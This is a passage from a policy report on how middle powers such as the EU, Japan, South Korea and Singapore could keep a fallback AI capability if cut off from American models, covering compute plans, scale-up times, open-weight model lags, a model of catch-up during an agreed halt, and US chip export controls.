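| Noetra, Japan | Planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips; 44 investors | Models for robots and industry | First major model planned for around fiscal 2028 |

Europe's public computing is respectable for science but small for AI. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, reports in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November. It also supports nineteen "AI factories", which help companies and researchers use such machines. But in October 2025 Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with nearly three-quarters in the United States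 and 15 per cent in China, according to the article on the OECD's site.

The gigafactories are supposed to narrow the gap. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), which draws on the tender documents, reports that each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest AI factory now running. The EU and eighteen member states would buy computing time from the consortia that build them. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that governments had committed only about €1 billion when the Commission opened the tender on 30 July, and that the chips would still be American.

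In October Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none. That alone proves little, since companies often bid at the last moment, but the organisers have since extended the deadline for one of the two categories to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) gives 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized sites. If the sites open on schedule, they would not be available to a European government facing a cut-off before mid-2028.

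Mistral is the obvious national organisation for a European coalition, but it is under pressure to shift away from developing its own models. Brookings finds that it still develops them but is expanding into selling computing capacity and hosting other companies' models. Brookings regards this as a warning about relying on a single European champion. For AI latency the expansion is partly good news, because in the first weeks of a crisis a government would need a company that can run any open-weight model on computers in Europe. However, Mistral's chips still come from Nvidia, and Microsoft is both a financier and a customer.

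Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend following the example of SEA-LION, which the government-backed organisation AI Singapore builds by further pretraining and fine-tuning models that others have published. They say it has built genuine capability below the frontier, but they give no budget or test results to show how far below. The method also relies on others continuing to publish. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that Alibaba released its two latest Qwen models without their parameters. Meta, which makes Llama, did the same with a newer model called Muse Spark, partly because it had crossed the company's internal safety thresholds. Singapore could keep using the versions it has or switch to other Chinese models, but its programme can improve only as fast as others choose to publish.

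South Korea comes closest to having the general-purpose ability that a fallback requires. Its science ministry says Epoch AI, a research group, added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. For 2025 the ministry counts 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean. These numbers show that Korean companies can repeatedly train notable models, which is the skill Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have. The counts do not measure quality, and Brookings judges the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

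Japan's Noetra, by contrast, aims to build models for robots and physical industry. A government agency selected it for this work, and Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are helping. It plans a multimodal model around fiscal 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. These models may suit Japan's strengths, but they would not soon replace American models in offices or software companies if Japan lost access to them. So Japan, which has the most advanced nuclear latency, has not yet built much latency in general-purpose AI.

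All of these programmes rely heavily on American chips, American or Chinese models, or both. Europe and Japan would remain vulnerable to an interruption in chip supply even if their computing plans ended their reliance on American models. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips jointly and keep some in reserve. Such a reserve is the closest AI policy comes to a stockpile, but the chips would lose value every year.

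### Leicht's objection

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote *The Moonshot* in the days after the June cut-off. He believes that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States cannot be trusted to share it, a middle power must compete at the frontier, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre".

He mainly opposes fast following, in which a developer stays some months behind the leaders. If Washington withholds the best models, he argues, a weaker one does not solve the problem, because rivals will have much better ones. If it doesn't, a country is better off importing them. Following also becomes harder as access to frontier models tightens, because developers can't distil a model they can't use and they lose the best coding agents. These are AI systems that write and run software, and they already do much of the work of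 building new models.

He then costs the alternative, with the caution that his figures are only of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips, with secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
| Staff, including pay to attract people from American companies | $65 billion |
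| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total of these items | $486–511 billion |

Leicht rounds this to $500 billion, and told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The founding members would probably be the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their security ties with Washington. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting.

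By this estimate, Europe's present plans are far from the frontier. JUPITER has less than 1 per cent of the chips Leicht's project would need, and seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have less than a quarter. The €30 billion that the Commission hopes to attract is about 7 per cent of his estimated cost. Leicht invites readers to treat the essay as either a plan or proof that the idea is hopeless, and writes that none of it will happen in the real world.

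Ward-Jackson and McBride could reply that he judges a fallback by a standard it was never meant to meet. They want Europe to "keep the lights on" during a disruption, and a public service that has lost its usual model gains a good deal from a somewhat worse one. Access is also rarely all or nothing. *Against Comparative Advantage* lists intermediate restrictions, such as slower responses or smaller allowances, and a fallback would help to make up for them. Nobody needs the fallback while access lasts, but governments that wait for a cut-off before preparing will have nothing to use when it comes.

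Leicht had accepted some of this. In *Import Imperatives* he suggested that European allies could jointly rely on a developer such as Mistral if suppliers cut them off, and *The Moonshot* still supports encouraging fast followers where ordinary economic policy can do it. He objects when governments mistake fast followers for a solution to the larger problem, or protect them by making people use their products. He jokes that French civil servants begin meetings with five minutes of trying to log in to a domestic substitute for Zoom. Ward-Jackson and McBride's promise of open-source purchasing carries the same risk if the share is large and the products are poor.

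Leicht's point about hidden models is harder to answer. The laboratory would mostly distil open-weight models, which nobody can take back after publication. But the French AI and Digital Council believes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek almost certainly closed much of the gap by distilling American models, and it reports that Fable 5 automatically limited itself when users tried to distil it. If such defences work, the published models will improve more slowly, and the gap between Europe's fallback and the frontier will widen even if Europe makes no mistakes. The plan would still protect routine services but offer little for cyber defence or advanced research, where his argument is strongest.

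### The case for adoption alone

Critics on the other side think even a fallback is a distraction. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, in *The smart second mover*, compare Europe with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which grew rich by applying technology that Britain had developed first. Europe has a large market and strong manufacturers, but pays two to three times as much for energy as the United States. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would have Europe put its political effort into faster AI adoption and rules that let companies switch AI suppliers easily, and leave model-building to others.

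Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, adds that the rules an AI developer follows matter more than its nationality, because a European company could also build models that conflict with European values. This is a fair answer to worries about bias, but it is less useful against a cut-off of American models, since EU law cannot force an American company to supply a model that the US government has forbidden it to export.

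The economics are also unfavourable to a European model. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm co-wrote after the June cut-off, notes that Meta was due to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and was still failing to catch up. Grimm argues that small differences in ability can produce large differences in profit, so the second-best model earns almost nothing. After using Fable, he found Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 painful to work with. He thinks Europe is safer as a major customer, because American companies would then lobby against restrictions.

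*Against Comparative Advantage* answers with the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country against building a steel mill because it lacked ore, skills and a large market. By 1985 the Korean company POSCO was producing steel more cheaply than Japan's Nippon Steel, which had been the most efficient producer. The example shows that present weakness need not be permanent, but steel changed slowly enough for a newcomer to learn an established process. A European AI developer would have to learn while the leaders were improving much faster.

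Garicano and Saa-Requejo have since moved towards AI latency. In the same month as the Lawfare article, they proposed that middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. They still expect most of the profit to go to companies that apply AI well, but they now want protection in case a government rations access or one supplier locks in its customers. They would maintain their model permanently, whereas Ward-Jackson and McBride would build a full-scale one only in a crisis. A permanent model would cost more each year, but users could rely on it from the first day of a crisis and find its faults beforehand.

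### Hedging as one strategy among four

Several governments are already combining these approaches. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in something AI developers everywhere need, as the Netherlands has with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has by hosting American data centres in return for access to advanced models. It can share costs and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with its own capabilities where independence matters most.

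Chatham House uses "hedge" more broadly than nuclear scholars do. For Chatham House, a state hedges by spreading its purchases so that no single supplier can control it, and the state may never plan to build a replacement for the best foreign model. Japan, for example, buys American chips, cloud services and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for government. AI latency combines hedging with sharing. Switching suppliers is a hedging practice, while the joint laboratory and trigger require a coalition.

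That combination has the drawbacks of both strategies. Chatham House warns that hedgers need experts who can make American, European and Chinese systems work together, and that all three sides may become suspicious of them. It recommends setting aside money and negotiating contracts with alternative suppliers in advance, which Ward-Jackson and McBride's trigger could then activate. Sharing makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American companies. A coalition of national laboratories without a common budget would look more like Gaia-X.

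According to Chatham House, hedging works best for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which can afford it, have the expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. Much of Europe has the money and expertise, but Grimm points out that eastern members of the EU rely on American troops to deter Russia and might give way if Washington objected. A coalition of the willing could go ahead without them, but it would have less money and fewer public customers for its models, and most of its members would still depend on the United States through NATO.

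## How long it would take to scale up from below the frontier

A fallback AI model helps only if it is ready before the crisis ends. In late 2026 a government with enough chips on its own territory could run a good open-weight model within days of losing access to American ones. Training its own model of similar quality would take months. A government that first had to build the data centre would need more than two years to match the best American models, which would keep improving in the meantime.

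### What a scale-up needs

Besides chips, a training run needs a building with enough electricity, a lot of data, and researchers with a working recipe, meaning the model design, data and settings that make a run succeed. The building usually takes longest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. The consultancy BCG (2026) counts affordable energy among the biggest bottlenecks and reports that Japan and the United States have had delays in getting new capacity running. The first EU gigafactories are on a similar schedule, about two years from the opening of the tender.

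The final training run uses only part of the chips a developer needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments, which developers run to find out which training recipe works. A state that bought only enough chips for the final run would have to copy a published recipe closely or risk losing months to a failed run.

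| Input | What sets the lead time | Whether a government can store it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and power supply | Construction and grid connection; about two years for a very large site | Yes, for many years |
| AI chips | The supplier's queue and American export rules | Yes, but they lose value every year |
| Text and other data | Collecting, licensing and filtering | Mostly, with updates |
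| Open-weight models | A download | Yes, but they fall behind the frontier |
| Training recipes | Published research and the state's own experiments | Only until better ones replace them |
| Research staff | Recruitment and practice | Only by keeping them at work |
| The training run | Usually less than nine months | No |

Japan's plutonium will hardly decay in a century, but a reserve of chips, the obvious thing to stockpile for AI, loses value in two ways. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so at that rate a government could replace a €1 billion reserve for about €300 million after three years. The reserve also shrinks relative to what the leaders use. The compute in a frontier training run has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continued, chips that were enough for a frontier run today would supply less than 1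 per cent of the compute for one in three years' time.

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent, as Iran did, takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapon grade. Similarly, a state that has saved a copy of an open-weight model can build on it without repeating the original training. But adapting the model takes engineers with recent experience, and the permanent laboratory that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose is largely a way to keep such people in practice.

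### Moving chips from users to training

A government in a hurry might take chips that already serve users and train models on them, since the same type of chip can often do both jobs. There are plenty of these chips, since Epoch AI finds that the top frontier companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Suppose a country has 20,000 chips training models and 80,000 answering users' requests. If a planned training run would take 15 months on the 20,000 chips, moving 40,000 more to training would cut it to five months.

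This is harder in practice because training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast connections, while chips that answer requests can work in small groups at scattered sites. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but that takes engineering effort. Some chips also suit one job better than the other. BCG reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips but still trained it at least partly on chips designed by Nvidia.

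A cut-off of American models would also send ministries and companies to domestic chips for their everyday work just when the government wanted those chips for training. In the invented example, users would have half as many chips as before and far more work to run on them. A state that plans to convert its chips in a crisis would have to decide in advance which users lose service.

### A fixed target and a moving one

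Unlike a first atomic bomb, the AI frontier is a moving target, and its speed affects scale-up time more than anything a middle power can do in a year.

Suppose a leading company uses a certain amount of computing power to train a frontier model in three months, and a state with a fifth of that computing power starts the same run when the company finishes. The state's run would take 15 months, so the model it matched would be 15 months old by then. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier run finished at the same time as the state's would be 5^(15/12), or about 7.5, times as large.

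Stopping earlier would not help much. After three months the state would have done a fifth of the computation in today's frontier run, but the frontier would have grown by half, so the state would again be 7.5 times behind. Its best option on those chips would be a run of about seven and a half months, which would leave it 5.5 times behind. To do better it would have to keep adding chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 each year.

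The newest estimates barely change this example. In November 2026 the central figure was still fivefold growth a year, and Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times. But growth could slow, because part of it has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects that around 2027 these will reach their economic limit of about nine months. The largest companies also cannot increase their share of the world's chips forever. If their runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the rate would be about 2.5 times a year.

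| Growth of frontier runs per year | Basis | Size of a frontier run after 15 months, compared with today's | After 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Top of the estimated range | 9.4 times | 65 times |
| 5 times | Central estimate | 7.5 times | 43 times |
| 4 times | Bottom of the range | 5.7 times | 25 times |
| 3.6 times | Runs stop getting longer | 5 times | 20 times |
| 2.5 times | Runs grow only as fast as chip sales | 3.1 times | 8.5 times |

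The last column applies to a state that starts with no data centre, spends 2.1 years building one and then trains for three months. A data centre sized for today's frontier run would be far too small by then at any of these rates. The state would have to plan for a frontier more than two years away, which is partly why Leicht's estimate for a European attempt is as high as $500 billion.

Now suppose the state wants only today's capability. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a run that would take 15 months today will take five months on the same chips a year from now. The run becomes ten months shorter even if the state does nothing in the meantime, provided the improvements are public.

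Waiting does not always bring the model sooner. A 15-month run that starts now finishes two months before a five-month run that starts in a year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, postponing a run by a month shortens it by more than a month only when the run would last longer than 12 / ln(g) months. At a threefold yearly gain, that is about 11 months. Epoch AI also counts chips getting cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months. A 15-month run exceeds both limits, so a short wait would bring the model sooner.

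Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more than those for compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from three to 60 times.

| Efficiency gain per year | Length of the run if the state starts in a year | Earliest finish, counted from today |
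|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 15 months (start now) |
| 3 times | 5 months | 14.4 months (wait 3.5) |
| 6 times | 2.5 months | 12.1 months (wait 5.4) |
| 60 times | About a week | 7.7 months (wait 4.8) |

A state that keeps its chips and staff gets steadily closer to a fixed level of capability at any of these rates. At the highest rate, the training run would no longer hold the state back after a year, and the remaining delay would come from people, data and testing.

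### What the data show about compute and efficiency

Past models also show the difference between the two targets. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, and the developer's skill. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

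Efficiency gains mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell about fiftyfold over roughly two years among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The gain that spread across the whole field was smaller, at 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. That is probably the best figure for a state without unusual talent, since the rest of the gain depended on what particular developers knew.

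The same regression gives a rough estimate of how a compute gap affects accuracy. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so the model of a state 7.5 times behind in compute would have about half the frontier model's odds, all else being equal. If the frontier model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly, the state's model would answer about 67 per cent. That accuracy would be tolerable for many office tasks but might not be in a contest between an attacker and a defender.

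The score that came to need only a fiftieth of the compute was just 15 per cent after a correction for guessing, so the study shows less about recent, more demanding abilities. Mertens and colleagues' data also end in early 2025, and they measure compute by model size and the amount of training data. They do not count the compute that models use while they answer, and developers have since gained a good deal by increasing it.

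More recent models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, the most of any model whose training compute it has estimated. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or one eighty-sixth as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and Grok 4 scores 147.

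JUPITER, Europe's largest public AI machine, has 24,000 chips. If each did a third of 10^15 useful calculations a second, roughly a third of the peak rate for chips of that generation, JUPITER would need about two years to repeat the Grok 4 training run and just over a week to repeat Kimi K2.5's. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in under six months.

This comparison probably makes catching up look easier than it is. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have trained it inefficiently. Moonshot's figure leaves out the experiments that led to the recipe and any help its researchers got from the outputs of larger models. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, the computing power for a model half a year behind the frontier would be within Europe's reach, though the skill to use it is probably scarcer.

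### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A state willing to run someone else's model does not need to train its own, so it is as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model. Estimates of that gap range from about three to nine months, depending largely on which tests the evaluator uses.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models released since January 2026 lagged the frontier by an average of four months, up from three in one of its earlier comparisons. They scored an average of eight points lower, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 14 points a year since late 2024. The lag can look shorter than the gap in ability because it is counted from the date when a closed model first reached the same score, and the frontier moves in jumps.

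Measured lags are longer on tests that developers have not seen in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests its developer chose, the model did about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran nine tests, two of which were not public, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

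The individual results explain much of the difference. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78, and on a set of difficult hacking challenges 32 and 71. CAISI is an American government body and has some interest in showing an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out having set the model up badly.

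A second index shows a similar lag in cyber security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

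The latest estimates of the gap conflict. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. In November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on a general index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and suggested that Chinese models' lag might widen to nine months.

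Tom's Hardware gives two reasons for the lag. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies have also made their models harder to distil, which is reportedly a problem for DeepSeek. This suggests that the lag depends on policy as much as on technology. A state that relies on open-weight models is exposed to measures aimed at China, even if its relations with Washington are good.

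A lag of a few months may not matter for the services that a fallback would have to keep running. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and office tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue, which nobody had managed with the open-weight models of early 2025. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in November, so a European government can now download a recent European model as well as Chinese ones.

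### What a halt at the frontier would change

All the calculations so far assume that the leading companies keep advancing the frontier. If they stopped, for example under an agreement between governments, a state that had been steadily falling behind would start to catch up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models how long scaling up would take. The model has a leader and a follower, and it covers the period in which AI systems go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Capability is measured on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

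The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In simplified form, its speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Own research speeds up as the follower's compute grows and as its models become better at helping with research. Diffusion depends on the gap, so it fades as the follower gets close.

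Gan calculated the values of these quantities that would produce a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He did not estimate them from data. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. For a gap of 100 units, the follower would gain about 10.6 units from diffusion in the first month and 2.4 from its own research. When only ten units remained, diffusion would add about one a month. Because diffusion slows as the gap narrows, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

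He then supposes that both countries stop by agreement while their stocks of chips keep growing. Compute doubles every six months, but because research has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, it starts from the same capability as before but with more chips, so it catches up sooner.

| When the follower secretly restarts | Time to reach the halted frontier |
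|---|---|
| At the start of the halt | 12 months |
| After 6 months | 10.25 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months |

Research capacity quadruples over those two years, but the catch-up time only halves, because buying chips does not speed up diffusion. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the same wait would cut its catch-up time by almost three-quarters.

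A shorter catch-up time makes the agreement harder to keep, because the leader has less time to notice a breach and respond. Each government will pay for inspections only as long as they cost less than it gains from the agreement. With the values Gan chose, inspections become too expensive once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the halt. Halving the price of inspections would delay that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make any agreement impossible. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time would be 4.4 months from the first day of the halt.

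The dates depend on invented national values, and Gan writes that no evidence guides some of them. The direction of the result is more reliable because it requires only that the frontier stand still, that the follower do some research of its own and that the follower's compute keep growing. In a variant where the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the catch-up time after two years is almost the same, at 5.8 months.

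In the model, the follower keeps adding compute as fast as the leader does, even while catching up. A middle power that bought a set of chips and stopped would take longer, roughly 15 months with Gan's other values unchanged. It would need just as long after a two-year halt, because its position would not have changed. In practice, new algorithms would probably shorten this somewhat, unless the agreement stopped that research too. *The Closing Window* argues that if algorithmic progress continued through a halt, dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that governments could no longer control them by watching large data centres.

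AI latency weakens during a race and strengthens during a pause. In a race, a state with a fixed stock of chips each month has a smaller share of the chips the frontier requires, and it gets closer only to older capabilities. In a pause, the frontier stops moving, so the state gets closer to it too. Nuclear breakout time is different because a hedger's distance from a bomb does not depend on whether other countries are improving their bombs.

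A pause also has drawbacks for the hedger. The follower loses the source of most of its progress when it has nearly caught up, so the last part of the gap takes the longest to close. Any lead it gains might not last. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly advanced from the start of a three-year halt would overtake the stopped leader, but the leader has more compute and would still reach the final milestone first after restarting.

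### If AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, the leaders' better models will help them build still better ones, and the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability.

In Gan's model, the same time lag becomes a much larger capability gap as AI research speeds up. Research is ten times as productive at the second milestone as at the first, for the same compute, and the leader covers the second half of the scale in the last three of its 18 months. At the start, a six-month lag is about 6 per cent of the scale. When the leader reaches the end, a follower six months behind would be only about 29 per cent of the way along. A government could truthfully say that it had kept its lag to six months while its model fell much further behind the leader's.

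Whether this happens depends on what would then limit research. If AI systems can supply the ideas, progress will depend more on how many experiments a developer can run, and therefore on its chips. That favours the leaders. Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, which also suggests the leaders have an advantage. But Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. If the returns are that weak, a lead in chips gives a smaller lead in speed.

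A state behind the frontier can also use AI systems to do research, if it can get access to them. Leicht's warning about losing access to the best coding agents applies here, because a cut-off would take away the state's research tools along with its models. An open-weight substitute would be some months behind at research, and the state would have fewer chips to run it on.

Leading companies may also share less. In April 2026, according to BCG, Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for its capabilities. The published lags compare models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a growing gap between the models companies release and those they use for their own research. If the leaders also kept their new methods secret, diffusion would slow. Gan estimates that halving the rate of diffusion would add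 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, more than twice the delay from halving the growth of the follower's research capacity.

Automated research would therefore probably widen the gap at the frontier. It might still make a fixed level of capability cheaper to reach if the efficient methods it found became public, because faster discovery would push progress towards the upper end of the estimates. A tax office that needs AI to answer letters would be better off, since the letters do not get harder, but a national cyber defence agency would face attacks that improve with the frontier and would be worse off.

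## Whether a leading state would tolerate an AI hedge

A government that hopes to scale up from below the frontier needs a large stock of AI chips, and it will probably use foreign models until it needs its own. American companies design most of the chips and build the best models, and the US government can stop them from supplying either. Washington could therefore cripple most AI hedges by refusing export licences, whereas it could not take back the enrichment plants that Brazil and Argentina had built for themselves.

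### How Washington controls chips and computing power

Under export controls, companies need a government licence to send certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American licences for advanced AI chips. It also claims authority over foreign companies whose chips or servers depend on American technology, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by ordering from a factory in Taiwan.

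In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published an "AI diffusion" rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The United States and eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and much of Western Europe, could buy chips with few restrictions. China and other adversaries could buy none. Everyone else was in a middle tier, where an organisation could import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence. For larger orders, organisations without American security approval shared a limit of 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

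The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. At the rate assumed earlier for JUPITER's chips, 50,000 H100s would need about a year to repeat Grok 4's training run. So the limits left room to train a model well below the frontier, but very little room to keep up with it.

American officials were mainly worried about China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from the week of the rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said Chinese companies were renting American chips from cloud providers, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese customers. But Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, thought the rule also addressed the broader question of whether huge "sovereign" AI facilities in places like Kazakhstan were good for American security. So some people close to the policy saw independent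 computing power abroad as a concern in itself.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that the administration would instead negotiate chip exports country by country. Hours after the announcement, during Trump's visit to the Middle East, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia. BIS also warned that using AI chips from China's Huawei anywhere in the world risked violating American rules, which made it harder for a hedger to buy elsewhere.

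As a condition of the Gulf sales, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended this approach. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials, and anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more would also have had to invest in the United States and obtain security assurances from their own government. The department soon withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

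An EU gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have fallen in the middle band, so European governments would have had to let American inspectors into a facility meant to make them less dependent on the United States. A dollar-for-dollar requirement would also have doubled the €30 billion that the Commission hopes to raise for its sites, although the Europeans would have owned assets in return.

### The rule of November 2026

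On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule that replaced the diffusion rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide computing power above a set limit to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips running at full power. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would take nearly nine months to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model. The limit is therefore low enough to constrain developers well below the frontier, at least Chinese ones.

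BIS also began to require licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that they will be diverted to unauthorised users. Thailand was included even though it is an American treaty ally. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), recipients with an American parent company need no licence if the supplier reports the shipments. A Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to import chips that an American company can install in Brazil without one. This favours the arrangement that Washington reportedly offered Saudi Arabia for enrichment, in which an American company would run the plant. Buyers in the Emirates also usually need a licence, but unlike with Brazilian buyers, BIS presumes that it will approve their applications.

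The United States also keeps authority over chips after they are exported. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs American authorisation to start using chips it already owns to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The United States keeps similar rights over uranium it has supplied, which is why Japan needed American agreement to reprocess spent fuel at Tokai.

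The rule is fairly mild for Europe and Japan. Data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and nothing in the rule limits what a French company may train for its own government. But one detail could affect a European laboratory. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS counts computing power that a data centre provides to a customer who is in turn "providing" models to a Chinese company. It is unclear whether publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download would count as "providing" it. If it did, the open-weight models that Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to adapt and share could put its chip supply at risk.

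The legal basis for controlling cloud computing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and that Congress never passed a bill, supported by BIS, that would have given the agency authority over such rentals. A court might strike down part of the remote-access rule, but that would not help a hedging state much, because the controls on shipping the chips themselves are much older and have a firmer legal basis.

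### The frontier models withheld in 2026

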